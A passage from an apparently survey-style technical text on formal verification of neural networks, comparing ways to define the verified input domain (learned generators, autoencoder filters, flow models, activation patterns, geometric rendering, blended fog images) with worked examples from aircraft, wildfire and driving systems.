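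The local proofs leave the space between the regions unverified. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet worked out how well the local properties approximate the global ones. The gap could be large, because the stability queries change at most 16 inputs at a time, and a new flight would probably differ from every recorded one in more than 16 inputs.

ForMuLA also included a check on whether the data covered the domain. Stefani and colleagues criticise this check because the engineers demonstrated it on only two categories, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and judged the result by eye.

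The stability regions are also still boxes, though small ones. If two consecutive readings from the same sensor can each vary by 40%, the verifier may raise one and lower the next, which a slowly wearing bearing might never do. An engineer who knew the largest possible change $\delta$ between consecutive readings could add

$$-\delta \le x_{t+1} - x_t \le \delta$$

for each time step $t$. These constraints have the same form as the limit on the two sensors, and they need no hull. But $\delta$ has to come from the mechanics of the bearing and the specification of the sensor, not from the recordings.

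## Drawing the domain with a learned model of the data

Neither a box nor a hull works for the runway camera. Most pictures in the box are random noise, and a hull of recorded pictures leaves out most new ones. The hull also contains mixtures of recorded pictures. If one has the centreline on the left and another has it on the right, their average is in the hull and shows two faint centrelines.

Small boxes around individual recordings cover even less. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that boxes letting each pixel of a handwritten digit change by up to 20% of the brightness range contained no test pictures. Listing every possible picture is also infeasible. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites 10<sup>400</sup> as a very conservative lower bound on the number of 1,200-by-1,200-pixel pictures a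 camera could take.

Several research groups have therefore trained a second network to define the verified set. It learns from example pictures, so nobody has to write down what a runway looks like.

### A generator in front of the network

An engineer can search a hull through its corners by putting a linear layer in front of the network. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, put a trained generator there instead. The generator was usually the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder compresses a picture into a few numbers, called latent values, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Training makes the latent values follow a bell curve around zero, so decoding random values from that curve gives new pictures that resemble the training data.

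With the decoder $G$ in front of the network $N$, the query becomes

$$\text{for all } z \in [-c, c]^d:\quad N(G(z)) \in Y,$$

where $d$ is the number of latent values. The verifier searches a box again, but every point in the box now stands for a generated picture. With two latent values and $c = 3$, the box contains about 99.5% of the values that the bell curve produces.

Toledo and colleagues tried this on a network that recognises small pictures of clothing. They wrote 20 properties, one of which required the network to rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it recognises a sneaker. They then searched for violations with four attack programs and three verifiers. Without the decoder, the counterexamples looked like noise or meaningless blocks. With it, most looked somewhat like boots, trousers or sandals. One verifier, nnenum, also proved 25 problems with the decoder, whereas no verifier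 proved any without it. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because nnenum stopped with a numerical error on many of the problems without the decoder.

Toledo and colleagues also scored each counterexample by how well a larger VAE could rebuild it. The median score rose from under 0.1 to above 0.6. But the decoder's counterexamples tended to score higher than real test pictures, so the score probably depends on how easy a picture is to rebuild as well as how realistic it is.

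A proof of this kind covers very little of the space of possible pictures, which has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, because a decoder with two latent values generates only a two-dimensional surface in that space. Camera noise alone would move almost any real picture off the surface. The engineer could include nearby pictures by letting every generated pixel vary slightly, but this adds 784 inputs to the query.

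The choice of generator also affects what the search finds. Toledo and colleagues used only an attack program on a drone's steering network with 475,000 neurons, because the network was too large for the verifiers. The program found violations of all ten properties without a generator, six with a VAE, and only two with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained to fool a second network that separates real pictures from generated ones. A failed search doesn't prove that a property holds, but the engineer would have to decide which generator to rely on.

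Generators have since become part of VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark in which a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. The generator receives the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the estimate matches the distance given to the generator.

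### A test for familiar pictures

Xie and colleagues use the second network as a filter instead. They call their approach neuro-symbolic because it combines logical formulas with networks. (The term has another meaning in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), where the system under test itself combines a network with logical rules.)

The filter is an autoencoder $g$, which compresses each input and rebuilds it. It should rebuild familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the query considers only pictures that it rebuilds to within $\epsilon$:

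$$\text{for all } x:\quad \text{if } |x_i - g(x)_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i, \text{ then } N(x) \in Y.$$

This acts as a precondition, but Xie and colleagues write it into the postcondition because the verifier has to run $g$ before it can apply the test. The verifier analyses both networks together.

Suppose an autoencoder for the two sensors stores only the average $m$ of their readings and returns $(m, m)$. Each returned value is off by half the difference between the readings. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the filter accepts exactly the pairs that differ by at most 0.2, which is the constraint the engineer wrote by hand. It rejects (1, 0), because the autoencoder returns (0.5, 0.5).

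The filter wrongly rejects (0.7, 0.25), the pair that occurs in cold weather, as the engineer did. It also accepts (5, 5), because it rebuilds that point perfectly. No reading exceeds 1, so the query still needs the box to exclude such points.

For their comparison on handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and gave the classifier and the autoencoder one hidden layer of ten neurons each. They tried to verify that the classifier's confidence score exceeds a threshold whenever it recognises a certain digit. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples were often random noise, and the researchers found none that looked close to the original data. They show two counterexamples found with the autoencoder, both of which resemble digits.

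Those two are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how many of the others looked like digits or how many real digits pass the filter. The filter may reject many real digits, because ten neurons can rebuild a picture only roughly and a single badly rebuilt pixel is enough for a picture to fail. Every run on digits or traffic signs with the autoencoder in the query returned a counterexample, so the experiments never proved the property for familiar pictures alone. Xie and colleagues point out that they had not trained the classifiers to satisfy it.

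The same framework can handle conditions that people express in words. In one of its examples, a car must slow down whenever a second network detects a stop sign. For the runway camera, an engineer could train a second network to recognise a dry runway and add "if this network classifies the runway as dry" to the query. A verifier could then process the ODD's dry-runway condition, but the second network's output would define "dry".

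### Ranking pictures by probability

A flow model assigns every picture a probability density, which measures how common the picture is, unlike an autoencoder's error. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a flow model to let an engineer select, for example, the most typical 1% of pictures.

A flow is a network that can run in both directions. Forwards, it turns latent values into a picture, and backwards it recovers the latent values from the picture. It needs as many latent values as there are pixels, so its pictures fill the space instead of forming a thin sheet. A common building block splits the values into two groups, leaves one unchanged and adds something to the other:

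$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 + m(x_1).$$

Here $m$ can be any ReLU network, and subtracting $m(x_1)$ undoes the step. For the two sensors, one such layer could turn latent values $z_1$ and $z_2$ into the readings $z_1$ and $z_1 + z_2$, so that $z_2$ is the difference between the readings.

This step shifts points around but never stretches or squeezes the space. The other layers in VeriFlow may stretch it, but by the same factor everywhere. The ranking therefore survives the trip through the flow, and the most probable latent values become the most probable pictures. Abu Zaid and colleagues mostly draw the latent values from a Laplace distribution, whose density depends only on the sum of their absolute values. The most typical pictures are then the ones that the flow $F$ produces from

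$$|z_1| + |z_2| + \dots + |z_d| \le r,$$

where the engineer chooses $r$ to include the desired share of the distribution. This set has flat faces, so a verifier can search it with the flow in front of the classifier.

The experiments used handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, with a separate flow for each digit. The property again required the classifier's confidence to exceed a threshold whenever it recognised a certain digit. Without a flow, the counterexamples were noise. When Abu Zaid and colleagues restricted the search to the most typical 1% of images, the counterexamples for 7 and 8 looked like those digits.

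They then kept the set fixed and varied the threshold from 1 to 15. Some thresholds produced less typical pictures than others. The low thresholds seem more likely to have done so, because only a picture with a very low confidence score can violate them. So the realism of a counterexample depends on the property as well as the set.

In another experiment, Abu Zaid and colleagues used a flow to find unusual pictures. They searched the tail of the distribution, leaving out the most extreme 1%, for pictures that the classifier labels with too much confidence. The solver returned odd but recognisable digits. This kind of search could help show how a network behaves just outside its domain.

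The run-time comparison used a property that holds: the classifier labels every picture in part of the typical set for 0 as a 0. The times for Marabou and for ERAN, a bound-propagation tool, grew in proportion to the classifier's depth, up to 15 layers. Marabou was up to 70 times slower, but both finished within seconds. Enlarging the input set made a much bigger difference. Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a set that took ERAN 20 milliseconds.

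Even a proof over the full 1% set would not apply to the other 99% of digits. To cover 99.9%, a developer would need a much larger set, and Marabou performed poorly on larger sets.

### Strange corners

The set meant to contain typical pictures also contains unrealistic ones. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that solvers tend to pick extreme points, which often produce such pictures even within the top 1%.

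The reason is the number of dimensions. With 100 latent values from a standard Laplace distribution, the sum of their absolute values is usually close to 100, and the limit $r$ for the top 1% is about 78. At a corner of the set, one latent value is 78 and the other 99 are zero. A value that large turns up about once in 10<sup>34</sup> draws, so the flow was almost certainly never trained on anything like it. The corner still belongs to the set because it has the same density as any other point whose absolute values add up to 78.

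Abu Zaid and colleagues reduced the problem by using a distribution in which the sum stays small however many latent values there are. They still consider calibrating these sets an open challenge that has received too little attention.

### Which neurons fire

Geng and colleagues do without a second network. They define the set by the neurons that fire inside the network under test.

The pattern for the digit 0 comes from running many pictures of zeros through the network and recording whether each ReLU is active or inactive. If a neuron is in the same state for at least 99% of the pictures, the pattern fixes it in that state. Otherwise, the neuron is free. The verifier then tries to prove that the network labels every input matching the pattern as 0. If that fails, the engineer can also restrict the inputs to a small box around a reference picture. The fixed neurons make the proof easier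 because the verifier no longer has to consider both of their states.

They then enlarge the set by freeing one fixed neuron at a time, running the verifier again, and keeping the neuron free if the proof still holds. The table gives the results for a network with 1,024 hidden neurons.

| Digit | Fixed neurons, before and after | Test pictures that match, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.5% → 98.8% |
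| 1 | 745 → 491 | 70.1% → 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 → 506 | 75.2% → 97.5% |

The procedure called the verifier 751 times for the digit 0. A faster version that frees neurons in random groups needed 33 calls, and its pattern still matched 93.0% of the test pictures. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, Geng and colleagues could only estimate the patterns, because no current verifier can handle a network that large.

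They also illustrate the method on ACAS Xu, using the region of a head-on encounter where the advisory is "weak left". Boxes around three reference points covered 4.2% of that region, and the enlarged pattern covered 32.4%. MathWorks, however, proved 99.0% of a different two-dimensional slice by cutting it into ordinary boxes. Activation patterns seem more useful for images, where cutting the input space into boxes is infeasible.

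The problem is that the pattern describes the network rather than the world. If the network misreads an unusual 0, the picture probably activates different neurons, so it doesn't match the pattern and the failure lies outside the verified set. Enlarging the pattern until the proof fails also comes close to choosing a domain to fit the proof. The pattern is better suited to the kind of map Ryan and McDermid want, which shows where the network works. The proof becomes useful in operation if the system checks each picture against the pattern and doesn't rely on the network when the picture doesn't match.

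### Comparing a learned judge with a person

The study by Afzal and colleagues offers some evidence of how far an engineer can trust one network to judge another's counterexamples. It counted the counterexamples with a defensible label. Sorting thousands of pictures by hand was impractical, so the researchers mostly used a panel of other classifiers, nine for digits and 13 for small photographs. A label counted as defensible if about 30% of the panel agreed with it.

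Across all the networks tested, the panel called 190 of 3,320 digit counterexamples and 75 of 2,231 photograph counterexamples defensible. Afzal and colleagues then checked counterexamples from one digit network and one photograph network by eye.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples checked | 695 | 615 |
| Defensible according to a person | 79 | 35 |
| Of those, also defensible according to the panel | 35 | 8 |
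| Defensible only according to the panel | 13 | 4 |

The panel missed more than half of the defensible answers for digits and more than three quarters of those for photographs. It looked accurate overall only because most counterexamples were obvious errors. Deciding whether a picture belongs to an ODD is hardly easier than judging its label.

The panel still saves the developer time. When Afzal and colleagues told the verifier to accept any label the panel considered plausible for the original picture, the number of digit counterexamples with defensible answers fell from 79 to 22. Most of the remaining counterexamples were genuine mistakes.

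### What the proof now depends on

The main objection to all these designs is that the guarantee depends on a model that nobody has verified. It may exclude rare but real inputs or admit impossible ones. A proof needs a set that includes every real input, even if it also includes some impossible ones, and training doesn't guarantee such a set.

Suppose all the runway recordings come from summer, and on winter mornings the control tower casts a long shadow across the centreline. The ODD permits this shadow, but a generator trained on the recordings never produces images of it. If the steering network was trained on the same recordings, it is also more likely to fail on such images. The verifier could then report a proof without having checked them.

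Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data, preferably with a different architecture. That helps if the new data include winter. But two collections can share gaps. Goldman and Tsotsos list many causes, such as photographers preferring sunny days.

A defender of learned models can reply that every verified set rests on assumptions, and that a trained model at least makes them explicit and testable. Anyone with the model can run it on new recordings and count how many fall outside the domain. This is easy with a flow, because the engineer can invert it and check whether each recording's latent values are within the limit.

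The number of recordings limits what this test can show. If the model accepts 3,000 independent recordings in a row, the engineer can be 95% confident that it excludes less than about 0.1% of real inputs. To show with the same confidence that it excludes fewer than one in a billion, the engineer would need three billion recordings. Goldman and Tsotsos give a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour as the limit for key aircraft components.

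The calculation also assumes that the recordings are a random sample of what the camera will see. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that such a sample is usually impossible to collect for images. They allow exceptions, such as every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year, if X-rays there don't change much from year to year. Recordings from a single airport might similarly suffice for a camera used only there, but not for one that has to work at any airport.

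*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative models to verify classifiers under realistic changes to their inputs. It notes that a specification built on such a model is only as good as the model's match with reality, and proposes that people inspect pictures of both the changes the model has learned and the counterexamples.

Inspecting counterexamples works well for catching impossible inputs. Toledo and colleagues mention a generated picture of a sandal that seems to be printed on a shirt, which a person would spot immediately. But only the inputs that the model leaves out weaken a proof, and inspection can't catch them because they never appear among the counterexamples.

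A learned domain's assumptions are also less explicit than the reply suggests. An engineer who reads "the sensors differ by at most 0.2" can ask whether that holds in cold weather, but nobody can tell from a decoder's weights that winter shadows are missing. Developers can test a learned domain, as the reply says, but testing can't justify it the way physics can justify a bound on a sensor.

None of this matters much for finding faults, because a realistic counterexample is worth investigating wherever it came from, and a person can judge it by looking at it. For certification, a proof over a learned domain is much weaker evidence. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply the second network. This would prevent a developer from picking a model that happens to exclude the failures, but the regulator would have the same difficulty collecting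 the pictures.

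## Drawing the domain in physical parameters of the scene

The latent values of a learned density model have no fixed meaning, so nobody can look up their limits in an ODD. An engineer can instead choose quantities that an ODD might already list, such as a car's distance from a lane marking or the angle of a camera. A map $R$ from those quantities to a picture then goes in front of the network $N$, and the query becomes

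$$\text{for all } c \in C:\quad N(R(c)) \in Y(c),$$

where $C$ is usually a box with one range for each quantity.

The acceptable outputs now depend on $c$, which makes new properties possible. The query now contains the true value, unlike in the earlier example of two iced-up sensors. If $c$ is the distance to a lane marking, the query can require the network's estimate to be within 25 centimetres of $c$. Counterexamples are also easier to investigate. If the verifier finds one at a distance of 2.4 metres and an angle of 3 degrees, an engineer can park a car there and take a real picture.

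As with a learned density model, the proof covers only the pictures that $R$ produces.

### Learned image generators

In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) trained a decoder on 10,000 simulated pictures of a lane marking, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The decoder draws a picture of the line from the car's distance and angle to it, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. They divided the ranges of distance and angle into 400 cells and used a solver to check whether the estimate is always within 25 centimetres of the true distance in each cell. In 208 hours, the solver proved this for 55% of the cells, found counterexamples in 14% and could not decide the rest. Serrano and colleagues call the result correctness "modulo the learned decoder", which leaves open how faithful the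 decoder is.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the idea to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of Reluplex.) Their generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two latent values that stand for anything else that changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Each picture has only 128 pixels. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it. If it starts with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, it reaches the area around the centreline within 16 seconds.

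They also measured how much the generator leaves out by using a verifier to find, for each training picture, the closest picture the generator can produce. This showed that one version of the generator, which they rejected, drew the runway only as it looks between two dashes. But the training pictures came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of one runway, so a good score doesn't show that the generator covers real runways, or even the rest of the simulated one.

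After the first verification runs, Sydney Katz and colleagues noticed that latent values near the edge of their range often produced images with visible flaws, so they narrowed the range from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8]. This reason didn't depend on the controller, and they checked that the narrower range hardly changed the distances to the training images.

Later work made the proofs tighter and the networks larger. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) joins several control steps into one large network, so the verifier rounds its result to whole cells less often. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than the new method's. The paper also applies the method to an emergency-braking system over 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. Analysing one step at a time proved none of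 them safe, but analysing three steps together proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 of the others, and the remaining 3,868 stayed undecided.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety on generated pictures "does not guarantee safety in the real world". In the braking example, four latent values represent the car's surroundings, each limited to between −0.01 and 0.01. This range may allow very little variation in the weather or the look of the car ahead, depending on how the generator uses the values.

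*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) checks five properties of two steering networks, in under a second per property. The method resembles those that use physical parameters, but its eight inputs are latent values. Parameshwaran and Wang group simulated pictures by steering command and draw a convex hull around each group's latent values. One property, for example, requires the network to steer right on everything in the "right" hull. Both networks satisfied all five properties on clean pictures. When the pictures and the hulls also included brightness changes of up to 50%, the larger network failed two of the five.

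The definition of the groups is a problem, because the paper's formula puts a picture in the "right" group if the network under test steers right on it. A right-hand bend on which the network steers left would then never enter the group, so the domain would exclude by definition the errors that the proof should rule out. Elsewhere, Parameshwaran and Wang describe the labels as steering commands that the simulator's autopilot recorded, which would avoid this problem. They also assume that replacing a picture with its reconstruction changes the steering only slightly, and they aim for a change of about 1%.

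### Pictures from geometry

For simple scenes, an engineer can calculate the image instead of learning it. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, wrote the geometry of a pinhole camera as a ReLU network and set its weights by hand. The scene consists of the two edge lines of a runway, and a pixel is 1 if a line crosses it and 0 otherwise.

Under perspective, an object's position in the picture depends on its sideways offset divided by its distance, and a ReLU network can't divide exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the picture. Checking whether a line crosses the edge of a pixel then takes only weighted sums and absolute values, which ReLUs can compute. This needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for two lines in a 16-by-16 picture. The resulting network matches an ideal camera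 exactly, but it doesn't model camera noise, weather, shadows or tyre marks.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), from Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, calculate how an existing picture would change if the camera moved. They present camera movement as one of the variations within an ODD that a developer has to cover. If the scene is flat, like a road sign or runway markings, a formula called a homography relates two views of it. For every pixel in the new view, the formula gives the matching point in the original picture, and the program blends the brightness of the pixels around that point.

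In one of their examples, the camera turns by up to 10 degrees while looking at a stop sign, and a single pixel goes from black to white to grey. Checking the pixel only at 0 and 10 degrees would miss the white in between. The method samples its brightness at many angles and fits straight lines above and below the samples. It then calculates how fast the brightness can change between samples and moves the lines outwards far enough to guarantee that they contain every value. A verifier can use these lines as bounds. With this method, the researchers found that some VNN-COMP networks were systematically weak against camera movement and that a runway-detection network was also vulnerable.

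Durand and colleagues don't need a simulator or a learned generator, and if the original is a photograph, its light and surface detail are real. But the conditions stay as they were when the photograph was taken, so a photograph of a scene on a dry morning only yields views of that scene on a dry morning from other angles. The method also assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves.

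Other researchers have extended the geometric approach to scenes that aren't flat or don't move as one piece. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) moves each object in a picture separately, for example the two arms of a double pendulum, and bounds every pixel of the combined picture. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds all the pictures that a camera could take while moving through a three-dimensional scene made of more than 750,000 soft blobs. Such a scene can look much more realistic than two runway lines, but the blobs are usually fitted to photographs, so the proof again depends on a fitted model.

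Geometry can also give guarantees for estimating a camera's position from an image. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) derives the weights of its image generator from coordinate transformations and guarantees a maximum position error, as long as the noise in the image stays within a set limit. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) covers all six dimensions of the camera's position and orientation.

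### A wildfire detector

veriFIRE, a project of the defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applies this approach to an industrial system. An aircraft carries an infrared camera, and one network picks out suspicious spots. A second network receives two small pictures of each spot, an earlier one without a fire and the current one, and returns a confidence score. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, verified two properties of this second network. They used 2,011 real background recordings and added artificial fires, as the developers had done for training.

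The first property is about brightness. If $b$ is the background and $t$ is the pattern of the fire, the picture with a fire of strength $s$ is

$$L(s) = b + s\,t.$$

This is a linear layer with one input, so the researchers could put it in front of the network without approximation. They required the score at every strength from 1 to 2 to be at least as high as the score at strength 1.

The second property is about blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its light over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The patch depends on four quantities: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the central pixel, its brightness, and a blur value that differs slightly between sensors. The detector's score must stay above the alarm threshold for every combination of these values. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a function that calculates the patch, but it contains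 operations that verifiers don't support well. Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained a small network to imitate it and put that emulator in front of the detector.

| | Brightness | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities that vary | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 | 548 |
| Counterexample found | 877 | 212 |
| Out of time | 0 | 1,251 |
| Average time for a proof | 237 seconds | 8,014 seconds |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 seconds | 44 seconds |

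The blur queries ran on a graphics processor with a four-hour limit, while each brightness query needed only one ordinary processor and finished within about five minutes. The paper gives the number of blur queries as both 1,698 and 2,011, but the results add up to 2,011. The reported average of 2,188 seconds over all blur queries is too low, because it matches the table only if the 1,251 unsolved queries count as taking no time. If they count as four hours each, the average is about three hours.

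The brightness result shows that a stronger fire can lower the score in 44% of the cases, but even a drop from 0.99 to 0.98 would count as a violation, although the system would still raise the alarm. The query also misses some non-monotonic behaviour. A score that climbs from 0.6 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.7 passes, because it never goes below its starting value. The blur property is more relevant in service, because each violation is a fire that the network would miss.

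The blur proofs apply to the emulator's patches, not the manufacturer's. Refaeli and colleagues consider the emulator's error negligible because they found it to be below the sensor's noise floor on training and validation data. This evidence is sensible but comes from samples, whereas a verifier searches for the worst case, which might occur where the emulator is least accurate. A small error can also matter if the score is close to the threshold. The researchers plan to verify the emulator as well. If they proved that no pixel is wrong by more than some amount $e$, they could let each of the 25 pixels vary by up to $e$ in the query, and the proof would then cover the manufacturer's function. That would add 25 inputs to a query that already times out in most cases.

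Counterexamples don't have this problem. An engineer can put the four values into the manufacturer's function, run the detector on the result and see whether it still misses the fire.

### Steering between clear and foggy pictures

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) verifies steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It treats two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial, as separate ODDs. Each road has one network trained only on clear weather and another trained on clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks control only the steering, and the car always drives at 20 miles per hour.

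The researchers placed the camera at points along the route, which they call poses, and rendered each view twice, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. They then blended the two pictures:

$$x_p(s) = x_p^{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_p^{\text{fog}} - x_p^{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

This is linear with one input, like the brightness layer in veriFIRE. At each pose $p$, the verifier divides the range of $s$ into 16 slices and bounds how far the network's steering can deviate from its steering in clear weather.

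The limit on that deviation comes from the width of the lane. A centred car has 0.668 metres of room on each side. At speed $v$, a car with wheelbase $L$ and a constant steering error $\Delta$ drifts sideways by

$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta$$

in $T$ seconds. With $T = 1.85$ seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the available room. The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.0120. Ghalan and colleagues compare this with the average deviation over all poses, because a brief error in one direction tends to cancel out against an error in the other.

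They let the strength differ from pose to pose. The arterial has 133 poses, so even ten strengths per pose would give 10<sup>133</sup> combinations. The average is a sum with one term for each pose, so the verifier can find the worst strength at each pose separately and add up the results instead of trying every combination. This takes a few minutes.

The researchers also drove three laps in every condition at full strength. The table compares the laps with the verifier's results.

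| Road | Trained on | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | stayed in lane, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Highway | All four | stayed in lane, proved | stayed in lane, proved | stayed in lane, proved |
| Arterial | Clear only | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Arterial | All four | stayed in lane, not proved | stayed in lane, not proved | stayed in lane, proved |

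The verifier's results match the laps in ten of the twelve cases. The six highway cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the 1.85 seconds to fit the highway laps. They report that a fairly wide range of values would give the same highway results, and they used 1.85 seconds on the arterial without adjusting it.

On the arterial, the clear-trained network's average deviation at full fog was 0.69 times the tolerance, so a check of that condition alone would have passed it. The deviation peaked at 1.01 times the tolerance at $s = 0.41$. The difference was larger for low sun, with 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at $s = 0.60$. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure was "between the test cases" and that this explains why the car left its lane.

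A weakness at $s = 0.41$ can't explain why the car left its lane, because the laps took place in full fog, where the calculation gave a comfortable 0.69. The fog deviation at $s = 0.41$ is also only just over the limit. With $T = 1.83$ seconds instead of 1.85, the tolerance would be about 2% larger and the deviation would pass. Low sun is better evidence that an intermediate strength can be worse than full strength, but nobody has yet driven the car at intermediate strengths. The researchers say this deserves its own test campaign.

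The averaging may cause the mismatch. Suppose the deviation is twice the tolerance to the left on a quarter of the route, and two thirds of the tolerance to the right on the rest. The average is zero, so the network passes, but by the formula above the car would leave its lane in the first part. The deviation also excludes any error the network already makes in clear weather. On the arterial, the network trained on all four conditions passed the verifier's check in low sun, yet its car drifted 2.19 feet from the centre, all the room available. At night the car drifted only 1.00 foot, but the network failed the check.

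### Would patchy fog count?

The two disagreements both concern the network trained on all four conditions. It drove the arterial safely in fog and at night, and no single strength broke the tolerance. But when the strength could change from pose to pose, the average deviation reached 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and −1.210 times at night, where the sign gives the direction. The researchers found specific sequences of strengths that produce these deviations in the network's own steering, so the numbers don't come from loose bounds.

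No simulated drive could apply those sequences, because CARLA sets one fog density for the whole road. If the simulator defined the ODD, the sequences would be out-of-domain counterexamples and Liu could discard them. But fog on real roads often lies in patches, and a driver can go in and out of it several times in a few minutes. CARLA's lack of a setting for varying fog isn't a good reason to exclude it from the domain.

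Still, these particular sequences may be impossible. The poses are about 14 metres apart, and the worst sequence could jump from clear air to full fog and back between neighbouring poses. The set with one strength for the whole road is too narrow, and the set with a free choice at every pose is probably too wide. An engineer could limit the change between neighbours:

$$|s_{p+1} - s_p| \le \delta.$$

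This is the same kind of constraint as the limit on consecutive readings from a bearing. Checking it would take little extra work here, because the verifier has already bounded the steering for 16 slices at each of the 133 poses. A short program could search that grid for the worst path that never moves too far in one step. If that path stayed within the tolerance, the network would pass for all fog that varies that slowly. The value of $\delta$ would have to come from measurements of real fog.

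A camera sees the road ahead through all the fog in between. At the edge of a fog bank, the nearby road is clear and the distant road is hidden. No value of $s$ produces that picture, because $s$ changes the whole picture at once. Neighbouring poses also show much of the same road, so the fog in one picture has to be consistent with the fog in the next. Patchy fog belongs in the domain, but the blended pictures represent it badly, and a proof with the limit $\delta$ would still not cover the edge of a bank.

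The case for discarding the counterexample is stronger for night driving, since daylight doesn't appear and disappear every 14 metres. Street lamps do make the brightness vary, but blending a noon picture with a night picture doesn't reproduce their effect. Light and shade can alternate every 14 metres when the sun is low, but in that condition the network passed even when the lighting could be chosen freely at every pose.

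Until someone has measured how fast fog changes along a road, the fog counterexample should stand.

### Rendered fog and real fog

The blend also has a problem in uniform fog. In Koschmieder's standard formula for fog, the light from an object fades with distance while the fog adds its own grey light. The share of the object's light that gets through is $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ is the density of the fog.

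If an object is so far away that full fog lets through 25% of its light, fog at half the density lets through 50%, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. But an equal blend of the clear and foggy pictures shows 62.5%, the average of 100% and 25%. To match half-density fog, $s$ would have to be 0.67 for this object, but 0.53 for a nearer one that keeps 81% of its light in full fog. So no single $s$ gives the right picture at every distance.

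As a result, $s = 0.41$ doesn't correspond to any particular fog, so an engineer can't convert $s$ into a limit for the ODD, such as a visibility of 200 metres. One remedy is to render fog at several densities and blend only between neighbouring ones. Each blend would then be close to a picture the renderer could produce, and the fog density at each end of the blending range would be known.

Ghalan and colleagues first tried Koschmieder's formula itself, which has the advantage that its one free parameter is physical. It reproduced CARLA's foggy pictures fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in brightness on the road. But they abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. Formulas for night pictures failed in the same way. The network can steer differently on two pictures even when they look alike to a person and score well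 on a statistical comparison.

The same could be true of CARLA's fog and real fog. The researchers used the simulator as their reference, which makes sense for predicting simulated laps, but the experiment doesn't show whether CARLA's fog or the formula's is closer to real fog. If the formula's is closer, the stronger reaction is the one that matters on a road, and the proofs for fog are too optimistic.

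To find out, someone would have to compare the network's steering on real and rendered pictures of the same place. Ghalan and colleagues considered a public dataset that pairs real pictures in bad weather with clear ones, but the pairs come from separate drives, so the camera is never in exactly the same position. A difference in steering could therefore come from the changed view instead of the fog. They also left out rain, because CARLA draws it with a random element that two fixed pictures can't capture.

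A car parked in the same spot on a clear day and a foggy one could provide better pairs. With the visibility measured by an instrument on both days, the engineer could render the same two views and check whether the steering changes by the same amount between the rendered images as between the real ones. A few dozen such spots could quickly expose errors in the renderer, though they would be far too few to prove it accurate everywhere.

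## Whether the deployed system stays inside the verified domain

A proof over the verified set applies only while the network's inputs stay inside that set. Liu's reason for discarding a counterexample fails if the system can leave the domain unnoticed, and the critics' separate requirement for abnormal inputs is little use if nothing detects them. Developers can try to catch departures with a runtime monitor, a check that runs alongside the network in service. They can also analyse the network together with the vehicle it controls to find out which inputs the network can receive.

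### Proof, monitor and fallback

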